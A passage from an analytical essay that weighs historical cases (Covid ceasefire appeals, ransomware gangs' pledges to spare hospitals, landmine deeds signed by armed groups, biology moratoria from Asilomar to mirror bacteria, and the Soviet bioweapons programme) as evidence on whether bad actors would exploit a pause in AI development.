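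In *Pandemic Pauses*, Wise, Badanjak and colleagues (2021) found 25 ceasefires in 17 countries between March 2020 and March 2021. Only six were agreements between two or more parties, and only about half of the 25 mentioned Covid-19. Armed groups responded to the appeal more often than governments did. Nobody had kept comparable records of informal ceasefires in earlier years, so Wise and colleagues could not say whether 2020 had more of them than usual. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) found no significant shift in global levels of violence after the appeal.

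Many of the declarations were promises not to shoot first. The Thai rebels would hold back as long as government forces did not attack them, and the ELN reserved the right to defend itself. The conditional cooperators in the laboratory games behaved similarly, and these promises failed in much the same way. The Philippine government said it let its ceasefire lapse because the rebels were still attacking. Wise and colleagues report that the New People's Army resumed operations after 26 days. According to Rappler, Guterres complained in May that the pandemic might encourage some parties to press their advantage while the world was distracted, the same worry Ackman had about an AI pause.

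An appeal can still help a group that already wants to stop fighting. Fighters who stop risk looking weak, and a request from a respected outsider gives them an excuse. ETH Board's *Why conflict parties cease fighting* gives the example of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), a rebel movement in El Salvador, which presented a ceasefire as a concession to the UN Secretary-General. Researchers call this political cover, and Clayton et al. treat the 2020 appeal as one form of it, alongside mediation and religious holidays. Political cover could matter to the head of an AI laboratory who wants to slow down but fears his investors, though it would not sway someone who has no wish to stop.

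### Ransomware groups and hospitals

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In March 2020 Lawrence Abrams, the founder of the news site BleepingComputer, asked the operators of six kinds of ransomware whether they would keep attacking health organisations during the pandemic. Two of them, DoppelPaymer and Maze, agreed not to, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Ransomware Attackers Vow to Not Strike Healthcare During Pandemic* (2020).

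DoppelPaymer gave up little, since it claimed that it already tried to avoid hospitals and nursing homes. Maze promised to stop "all activity versus all kinds of medical organizations" until the virus situation had stabilised. According to BleepingComputer, it then leaked the data of Hammersmith Medicines Research, a company on standby to test coronavirus vaccines. Maze continued to say that it would not encrypt any medical organisation's files after 18 March, a narrower promise than its first. Nefilim, a group outside the original six, also said that it did not target hospitals.

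The gangs behind Ryuk and Sodinokibi, also known as REvil, did not reply. Their ransomware was among the most common at the end of 2019, according to figures from the security company Coveware in Vumetric's *Oh-so-generous ransomware crooks vow to hold back from health organisations* (2020). In October 2020, the FBI and two other American agencies warned hospitals of an imminent threat from ransomware, including Ryuk. In May 2021, another gang, Conti, crippled the computers of Ireland's public health service. It later handed over the decryption key without payment, but still threatened to publish patients' data.

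Even a sincere promise might not have bound everyone who used a gang's software. Many gangs rent their ransomware to affiliates, who choose the victims and share the proceeds, and TechTarget doubted how much control the leaders had over whom the affiliates attacked. Self-interest could also explain the promises. Ian Thornton-Trump, head of information security at the firm Cyjax, told CPO Magazine that the gangs were protecting themselves, because attacking hospitals in such a crisis would provoke a disproportionate response.

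The aftermath of the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 supports his view. The company shut down a pipeline carrying nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, and the US government made finding the culprits a priority. DarkSide, the gang responsible, said it only wanted money and would vet its affiliates' targets in future. Within about a week it told the affiliates it had lost control of its servers and was closing. Some criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware, and REvil announced limits on its affiliates' targets.

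Fear of pursuit thus produced a much faster and wider reaction than Abrams's question had, but it didn't end the attacks. REvil extorted money from the meat company JBS within weeks, and by July a new gang called BlackMatter, which security researchers linked to DarkSide, was recruiting. DarkSide's leaders may also have exaggerated their losses to keep their affiliates' share of the money.

### Landmines and Geneva Call

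The strongest evidence that a request can restrain an armed group comes from a process that is slower and more demanding than a public appeal. Only states can join the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, therefore offers armed groups a parallel "Deed of Commitment", in which they renounce the mines and accept inspection. It has since added four more deeds, on children in war, sexual violence, health care and starvation.

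Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains how an armed group comes to sign a deed. The group usually signs after long talks, and it must accept the text as it stands. It must also have a chain of command through which orders reach every level, and Geneva Call's staff must have direct access to the territory it controls. After signing, the group follows a timetable of training, orders and progress reports. If Geneva Call confirms a violation, it privately asks the group's leaders to put things right. It can also publicise serious violations and repudiate the deed, but says it has never had to.

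By January 2019, Geneva Call had talked to more than 120 armed groups and similar authorities, and more than 60 of them had signed at least one deed. Some signatories gave up weapons. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed 20,493 stockpiled mines. But the number of signatories is a poor measure of success because many were small factions. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, records 41 signatories of the landmine deed up to 2009, 17 of them in Somalia.

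Groups that want a state of their own have a particular reason to sign, because they need other countries to recognise them and signing helps show that they can follow the rules. Konaev and Fazal (2018), in *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*, found that strong secessionist groups were almost 60% more likely to sign the landmine deed than weak ones. Weak groups want recognition just as much, but they are less able to give up mines, which are cheap and help them hold off a better-equipped army. Signing almost never leads to recognition, according to Konaev and Fazal, though a signatory can gain local support and help with clearing mines.

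Jo's more general explanation, in *Compliant Rebels*, is that rebels who seek legitimacy are more likely to respect the laws of war than those who are indifferent to it. Those who seek it tend to have a political programme, close ties to a population, or foreign sponsors who care about human rights. The FMLN, for instance, published a defence of its methods and later became a political party. By contrast, the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone massacred civilians and won only 2% of the vote after the war. Groups that seek legitimacy seem to be a minority. Jo notes that 47 of 251 rebel groups (19%) had let the Red Cross monitor their detention centres, although her text gives the share as 30%.

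This does not prove that signing changes a group's behaviour, because a group may sign only what it already intended to do. The Sudan People's Liberation Army, for example, had stopped using mines before it signed. Gleditsch and colleagues tried to separate the effect of signing from the reasons for it. In a simple comparison, signatories used mines about as often as other groups. But Geneva Call tends to approach groups that use mines, and larger groups are more likely both to sign and to use mines. Signatories might therefore have used mines more often than other groups if they had not signed. When the researchers modelled the decision to sign and the use of mines together, signing appeared to reduce mine use significantly.

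The same method gave the opposite result for governments. Those that joined the Ottawa Convention used fewer mines, but mainly because the governments that joined were the ones that didn't use mines. The estimate for armed groups is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the statistical model and is based on few signatories. The researchers report that leaving out Somalia made little difference.

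Another of their results favours the critics of a pause. Armed groups were more likely to use mines when their government had signed the treaty, even after the same correction. Rebels may be exploiting their opponent's restraint, but other differences between the countries could also explain the result. Many armed groups never gave up mines. Landmine Monitor, which tracks the weapon, reported their use by armed groups in Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan and Gaza in 2023 and 2024, according to TRT World's *UN chief Guterres, Pope Francis call for end of anti-personnel land mines*. Several European countries have also moved to leave the Ottawa Convention, and Ukraine announced its withdrawal during a war, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge*.

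### Who might respond to a call about AI

The groups that held back usually gained something by doing so publicly, or lost little. Many companies and states that decline to pause AI development resemble the stronger rebels in that they want customers, allies or recognition and have leaders who can order people to stop.

People who build or misuse AI in secret have much less reason to respond to a public appeal. They can't get credit for stopping work nobody knew about, and announcing that they had stopped would expose them. They may have no population to answer to, and a group that wants to kill many people, as some groups interested in biological weapons do, will not be deterred by a warning that AI could help. Fear of pursuit might deter them, as it seems to have deterred DarkSide, but only if they think someone can find them.

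Stopping would also hurt some groups more than others. A small group could use an open-weight model as weak rebels use mines, as a cheap substitute for trained people. The group that gains most from the tool would then be the last to give it up. Also, no one can sign on behalf of everybody who has downloaded a model, as a rebel commander can for his troops. The affiliates of ransomware gangs already pose a milder version of that problem.

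The successes also come from groups that chose to make a commitment. Konaev and Fazal report very high compliance among groups that signed the landmine deed, but about half of the groups that Geneva Call approached had signed nothing by 2019. Only two of the six ransomware operations made a promise. Applying the signatories' record to groups that never replied would be a mistake, and a secret AI project would almost certainly be one that never replied.

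Even groups that kept their promises mostly changed their methods and not their aims. Jo distinguishes restraint during an armed struggle from giving up violence altogether, which happens occasionally. The leaders of al-Gama'ah al-Islamiyah in Egypt denounced violence in 1997, after relying on it for a decade, and issued a religious ruling against it. They were in prison at the time, so it is hard to attribute their decision to persuasion alone.

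A willing party may also refuse to make a commitment if nobody can verify that it has complied. The Free Aceh Movement, a secessionist group in Indonesia, declined to sign the landmine deed because the government would not admit inspectors. According to Konaev and Fazal, the group feared it could not disprove false accusations. An AI company that has really stopped development could have the same problem if its government keeps foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

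## Voluntary moratoria in biological research

Biologists have asked one another to stop dangerous work several times since the 1970s. These requests are more like a call to pause AI development than an appeal to a rebel army is, because they were aimed at researchers who need grants, journals and the good opinion of their colleagues, and not at terrorists. But the objection of 2023 predicts that less careful people will carry on when careful ones stop, and we can check that against half a century of experience in biology.

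### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and he phoned Berg to object. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

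By 1973 a simpler method had made such splicing possible in many more laboratories. A committee under Berg then asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Its open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in Science on 26 July 1974. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The committee kept the list short partly to make it easier for others to accept.

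Many scientists protested the halt on recombinant DNA experiments, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Cook-Deegan, who wrote the history *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a US bioethics commission in 1997, also describes it this way and knew of no violation while it lasted. This is the best evidence in biology that a public call can work on its own, because many laboratories were able and keen to do the experiments.

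They waited only seven months, however. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with safety rules, which banned a few experiments and let the rest go ahead under precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biological research, made the rules a condition of its grants. Some critics worried in 1976 that privately funded work would escape the rules, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) confirm in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that companies in fact complied voluntarily, and Grace reports that companies were stricter about it than most universities. But the rules allowed companies to keep working, so their compliance is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted a long halt.

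Grace credits informal pressure for the original moratorium, since nobody enforced it. The field was small, its most respected members had signed the letter, and few companies were involved. Scientists also feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. At Asilomar, a law professor frightened the participants by explaining who might be liable if an experiment hurt somebody, and they wrote their recommendations the next day. The NIH's control over grants better explains why researchers obeyed the later rules than why they halted their work, although those who hoped for another grant may have been thinking of the NIH during the moratorium too.

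The known breaches came after the halt ended. In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes using a carrier molecule that the NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, apparently misunderstood the difference between approval and certification at first. By Cook-Deegan's account, he knew the difference from 4 February but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a permitted carrier, and his laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt. A reporter for Science revealed it in September. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action, and the carrier turned out to be safe.

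Martin Cline's case was more serious. In July 1980 Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. This broke American rules on recombinant DNA and, more importantly, on experiments with human subjects. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the report on his misconduct to new grant applications. Cook-Deegan argues that if Cline acted to enhance his reputation, the punishment was fitting, because his reputation suffered most. Damage to reputation would not punish someone who had no scientific reputation and didn't want one.

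Cook-Deegan also describes a restriction that moved work out of public view. From 1980 the US government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, because its own regulations required approval from an ethics board that it had allowed to lapse. Private clinics continued the work, funded by patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Lawmakers had known that private work would continue, so the restriction was never an attempt to stop the research everywhere. The case still supports Nora Belrose's prediction that a partial halt to AI development would move work to places with less supervision.

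The halt of 1974 would be hard to repeat for AI. Berg thought the approach would no longer work. He said Asilomar succeeded "before an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed", while newer technologies are often tied to economic self-interest, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. AI developers already sell the product they would have to stop improving. Grace found that the biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be, and AI developers may share this weakness. The 1974 letter also had no effect on the people most likely to do deliberate harm, since the Soviet Union was secretly building up a biological weapons programme at the time.

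### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to refrain voluntarily. Cook-Deegan, writing that year, saw no urgent reason for anyone to clone a person, and suggested that the main purpose of a moratorium might be "to thwart an egocentric billionaire".

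A religious movement and a few fertility doctors openly defied the request. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA. Severino Antinori in Italy and Panayiotis Zavos in the United States made similar claims, also without proof.

The appeals didn't change what these people wanted, and the outrage gave Clonaid free publicity. The would-be cloners probably failed because cloning a person was too hard. Scientists did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013, and a team in Shanghai did not announce that it had cloned monkeys by Dolly's method until 2018. Technical difficulty has since become a weaker explanation for why there is still no confirmed human clone, but laws in many countries and a lack of customers may explain it as well as scientific norms do.

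The human cloning case is a poor guide to AI, mainly because few parents would pay for a cloned child, whereas a company can sell a more capable model as soon as it works. But an AI pause would be open to similar attention-seeking claims. A group could announce that it has broken the pause, and other developers might resume work before anyone had checked.

### Editing human embryos

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to the resulting child's descendants. Governments restricted such changes long before anyone could make them reliably. Germany made them a crime, while the NIH's advisory committee said only that it would "not at present entertain proposals" of this kind. The restrictions began to matter in practice after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA.

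In 2015 a group of biologists urged their colleagues not to use edited embryos to start pregnancies. Some of them had also led the 1974 call and presented the new one as its continuation, according to *Trust in Science* (2017). An international summit concluded later that year that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

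He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the experiment from the public but told several scientists abroad. Chinese authorities found that he had forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two of his colleagues received lighter sentences.

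The experiment led to a stronger call. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in Nature a global moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy. It would last a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself under agreed conditions. Three months later Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told the same journal that he was considering implanting edited embryos. Rebrikov first proposed to repeat He Jiankui's edit and later to help deaf couples have hearing children. In October the Russian health ministry called such work premature. Rebrikov had promised not to start a pregnancy without official permission, and nobody has reported that he started one.

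The call persuaded neither Rebrikov nor He Jiankui. But Rebrikov announced his plan in advance and asked for permission, which gave his government the chance to refuse. He Jiankui hid his plan, so the authorities could only punish him afterwards. A public call had little direct effect in either case, though the outcry over the twins had probably made the Russian government more likely to refuse.

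More than 70 countries now outlaw heritable editing, according to Asimov, but interest in it has returned. In May 2025, three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they were working towards edited embryos, beginning with laboratory research. American law still barred the drug regulator from considering a trial.

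The 2018 birth of gene-edited babies is the case that should most worry supporters of an AI pause. When researchers paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, the people who controlled the method depended on one another's good opinion. By 2018 gene editing was so cheap and widely known that a single small team could break the norm against starting a pregnancy with edited embryos. The threat of disgrace did not deter the team's leader, He Jiankui, who apparently expected admiration. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model is in a similar position, but needs less skill and no patients.

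### Influenza research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. After an outcry over whether to publish the methods, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, which they extended to about a year. When they ended it in January 2013, they asked laboratories in the United States, and those with American funding, to wait for new government rules.

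No signatory is publicly known to have broken the pause. Two teams had just shown that the experiments were possible, but only a few specialised laboratories could repeat them. The signatories also had good reason to expect governments to act if they did not. The pause ended before anyone had to choose between breaking it and losing years of work.

The US government imposed a longer halt in October 2014. It stopped funding new experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. It could enforce the halt on its own grantees by withholding money, but it depended on the goodwill of the other researchers. It resumed funding in December 2017, subject to a special review.

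Laboratories elsewhere were free to carry on, and some related work continued. In 2017 researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology published experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses, funded partly with American money. The NIH had decided the year before that the pause did not cover this work, a decision critics still dispute. Because of that decision, the researchers could continue without defying the pause. A law that paused AI training above a certain amount of compute would encourage companies to look for similar loopholes, as Belrose predicted.

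The influenza pauses also left earlier results available. Asimov points out that the mutations described in 2012 are technically easy to make, so safety depends partly on restricting knowledge of them. A halt to new experiments cannot restrict knowledge that has already been published.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on earth almost always uses only one. Proteins are left-handed and DNA is right-handed. Chemists can already make reversed versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and most medicines might not work against it, so it could spread among people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

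On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report on the danger, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had wanted to build such organisms but changed their minds while examining the risks. So a warning can change what people want to do, at least when they can check the argument for themselves and their careers or companies don't yet depend on the answer. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded work on mirror life, some of it as recently as 2019.

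International bodies have moved faster than governments. In February 2025, at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, nearly 100 experts signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life until there is convincing evidence that the risks would not be severe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026 the World Health Organization advised clear red lines around organisms that can reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). But *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, by Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), observed that as of July 2026, governments had not set out policies.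 RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* has since reported that American government documents mention mirror organisms and that restrictions may be coming, which would be a first step if confirmed.

The case for stopping early does not depend on persuading anyone malicious. It runs as follows.

1. Making a mirror bacterium would require several major advances that nobody has yet achieved, and a great deal of money.
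2. A malicious group could not make those advances alone. It would need methods that others had published over many years, and people who had learned to use them.
3. The scientists who would produce those methods mean no harm, and most of them would stop if they accepted the warning.
4. If they stop, the group never gets what it needs, even though it has agreed to nothing.

RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) makes nearly this argument. It predicts that creating the first mirror organism would take major scientific advances, but that the knowledge to reproduce and modify it could then spread quickly. The first creators' good intentions would therefore offer no protection, because a university laboratory that built a mirror bacterium to make medicines would also have done most of the work that a terrorist would otherwise have to do.

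The timing of a moratorium matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose open research would take 15 years to produce a mirror bacterium, and a hidden group can do 2% as much work per year. The group would need 750 years if it started from nothing, 100 years if the open laboratories stopped two years short of success, and about four years if they stopped one month short. The calculation assumes that the group's tools never improve and that it can do every kind of work, only more slowly, so the 750- and 100-year figures indicate little more than that the group would fail.

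Almost every capable laboratory must also stop. Fewer attempts would help if the harm were limited, but not much if a single success could cause a catastrophe. Grace makes a similar point about laboratory accidents. If dangerous organisms escape about once a month, precautions that halve the risk would make a disease that causes brief stomach aches half as common. If one escape would destroy civilisation, the same precautions would delay that by about a month.

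The second premise is doubtful for a rich state, which could pay for the missing research itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's view that those who might try to create it include people who reject the warning, believe they could control the risk, or think they could use mirror life as a weapon. RAND recommends engaging China early and sharing risk assessments openly, since it considers secrecy unworkable. These steps would address the state's intentions, but the argument about a closed path was meant to hold whatever a state intended.

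Useful research could also bring mirror life closer unintentionally. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and hardly anyone proposes to ban them. To produce them in quantity, chemists would like a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. RBC-Ukraine describes such a ribosome as a direct step towards mirror life. If a moratorium covered only the final organism, permitted research might leave a malicious group with just the last few steps to complete.

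Finally, the group's own abilities may improve. Newsbeast's *Τι είναι η «καθρεφτική ζωή»* reports an estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away, along with a warning that advanced AI could speed up its development considerably. The 2% in the example would then rise every year, and the moratorium would offer less protection even if no biologist broke it.

The 2024 warning also carried a risk, because it told everyone which organism to fear. That risk was easier to justify then than it would be shortly before scientists could make the organism, because a terrorist who read the report could not yet act on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes using the remaining time to establish a code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, which could lead to government action.

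The argument holds for AI abilities that no model yet has and that a malicious group could not develop alone. If leading developers stopped before creating them, the group would have to wait or find another source. The argument fails for abilities that open-weight models already have. The third premise is also much harder to satisfy for AI, because developers earn money from each advance along the way, whereas there is hardly any market for a half-finished mirror bacterium.

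### Temporary halts and lasting bans

A temporary moratorium may either be lifted fairly soon or become an indefinite ban. Scientists lifted the moratorium on recombinant DNA in 1975, and the American government ended its halt on influenza research funding in 2017. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons above ground in 1958, resumed in 1961, and made the ban permanent by treaty in 1963. Many countries later turned appeals against cloning and heritable editing into law.

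In biology, the voluntary halts with the best records of compliance were short. Researchers could expect to resume and had little time to fall behind rivals who did not stop. Cook-Deegan compares researchers in the 1974 halt to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps after an accident, and thinks they would have resisted a permanent speed limit. He suspects that stricter or less flexible rules would have led to more breaches. A lasting ban gives anyone who ignores it more time to get ahead, so it eventually needs courts and inspectors.

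A short AI pause might unintentionally become a long one. In 1975 scientists could agree on precautions and resume their research, then relax the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. European organisations and the NIH worked together on looser rules in 1978, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. It is less clear what evidence would justify ending an AI pause, because a model might behave well in tests and badly later. Governments that demanded proof of safety could extend a six-month pause for years, while hardware and algorithms improved and more people became able to ignore it.

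Surveys of technological restraint beyond biology list a surprising number of weapons and machines that governments could have pursued but didn't. Most of the thirty-odd countries that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller designed a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. Such lists are probably too short, because an abandoned project leaves fewer records than a finished one, and people later assume that it could never have worked.

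Surveys of technological restraint can also exaggerate it. Some include the electric car, which lost to petrol in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Many other examples concern only one country. The Soviet Union's decision to cancel a computer network, for instance, did not stop the internet from appearing elsewhere. Restraint is relevant to malicious actors only if it left nobody else able to do the work, and few of the surveys' examples meet that standard.

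Countries have more often held back voluntarily when a technology would take long and uncertain work to develop, when one institution controlled that work, and when there was nothing to sell along the way. Mirror life fits these conditions fairly well, but AI fits them badly because several companies and countries are competing and customers pay for each new model.

### Other reasons why people held back

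A moratorium can appear successful when nobody could have done the work anyway, or when the work offered no profit. The table compares the biological cases on both points.

| Work | Could anyone do it at the time? | Was there money in it? | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Yes, many laboratories | Little yet | None during the halt |
| Cloning a person, from 1997 | Probably not at first | Little | Only unproven claims |
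| Editing embryos for pregnancy, from 2015 | Yes, a small skilled team | Little at first; start-ups by 2025 | He Jiankui, 2018 |
| Making bird flu more contagious, 2012–13 | Yes, a few laboratories | Mostly research grants | None publicly known |
| Making mirror bacteria, from 2024 | No | Little before completion | None known |

Technical difficulty explains much of the success of the moratorium on cloning and nearly all of the success of the one on mirror bacteria. It can't explain the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, when scientists gave up experiments they could have done the following week. That pause is strong evidence that a public call can persuade cooperative people to stop. But embryo editing is the only case where a small team could do the work and the restriction lasted for years, and someone broke that restriction within about three years.

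The effect of low profit is harder to separate from that of good intentions. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning recombinant DNA research altogether, which suggests that money can weaken support for restraint even when it doesn't lead anyone to break a rule. No industry has been asked to forgo its main source of income under a biological moratorium. The restraint of companies under the NIH's rules comes closest, but those companies could keep developing their products.

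Some breaches may never have been discovered. The public learned about the rat insulin gene about six months after the researchers destroyed it, and about He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins were born. Both came out because the scientists worked among colleagues and wanted recognition. Cline could not keep his treatments secret even though he carried them out abroad. Someone who wanted a weapon would avoid publication and tell as few people as possible, so the lack of other known breaches is much better evidence about ambitious scientists than about malicious ones.

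Better detection could reduce that doubt, but only a little. Researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have proposed a test for mirror cells that uses fluorescent dyes and inexpensive optical equipment, Newsbeast reports. Its lead developer, Lewis Mackenzie, worries about irresponsible scientists and rogue states. His team has not yet demonstrated the method in practice but plans to do so with harmless organisms. Even if it works, inspectors will need a reason to visit the right laboratory.

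## Biological weapons bans and controls on DNA orders

Most moratoria in biology asked well-meaning scientists to be careful. To deal with people who want to spread disease on purpose, governments have relied on a treaty and, more recently, controls on what laboratories can buy.

### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. He said their consequences were "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" (quoted in Patrick and Barton 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). American officials then destroyed the stockpile while reporters watched.

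Britain proposed a treaty to make the ban general. The result, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They may work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines.

The British draft would also have banned research on biological weapons and allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention has never had its own inspectors, and Patrick and Barton describe its staff and resources as meagre.

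### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders had already decided to break the convention when the Soviet Union signed it. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that had begun in 1928. The new programme would use genetic engineering, which was just becoming possible, to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Much of it operated under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines.

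The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, with about 65,000 staff by the estimate in Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Several plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely. Most other countries' programmes were small and had only crude ways of spreading disease, according to Carus's *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (2017).

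Outsiders had an early clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty came into force.

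Exposure did not end the Soviet programme quickly. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. Negotiations over access to the military laboratories broke down in 1996. Patrick and Barton report that the American government believes Russia and North Korea still have secret programmes.

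### How Soviet officials read the American renunciation

Nixon's decision was a stronger signal than any open letter because the United States had stopped developing biological weapons, but it did not reassure Soviet officials. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons facility that was becoming a cancer laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing such weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

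Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, considers this distrust an important factor in the decision to expand. But he also describes people who had reasons to encourage it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the old programme, faced colleagues who thought biological weapons pointless now that the country had nuclear ones. He probably argued that the Americans had simply moved their work to companies and universities.

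Such a claim was hard to disprove, since the treaty had no inspectors and American companies and universities really were doing advanced biology. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American weapons programme had ended, but they would not necessarily have told the people making the decision.

The American government also undermined Nixon's announcement. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research since 1965. After the announcement, they used a double agent until mid-1971 to suggest that secret work continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their book that this "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials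 and scientists that the false messages had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. Both could be true if the messages increased the anthrax work within a programme that would have grown anyway. The archives that could settle the question remain closed.

The Soviet case strongly supports Schmidt and Sherman's claim that rivals would continue if America stopped. After the United States publicly renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. The renunciation may have encouraged some Soviet officials to pursue the weapons and others to oppose them. Zilinskas suggests that it strengthened the generals who thought the weapons useless, though they lost the argument.

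But the Soviet Union gained little from continuing its biological weapons program. Leitenberg found that its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and it couldn't deter anyone with weapons whose existence it denied. A rival that continued to develop AI during a pause could use the results openly, in its economy as well as its military, so the side that stopped would have more to lose than it did with biological weapons.

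The Soviet programme also relied on American work from before the halt. The American programme had already pursued almost all of the same research directions. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that had been declassified in the 1970s. The American government reclassified many documents in 2001, decades too late.

### How many states had programmes

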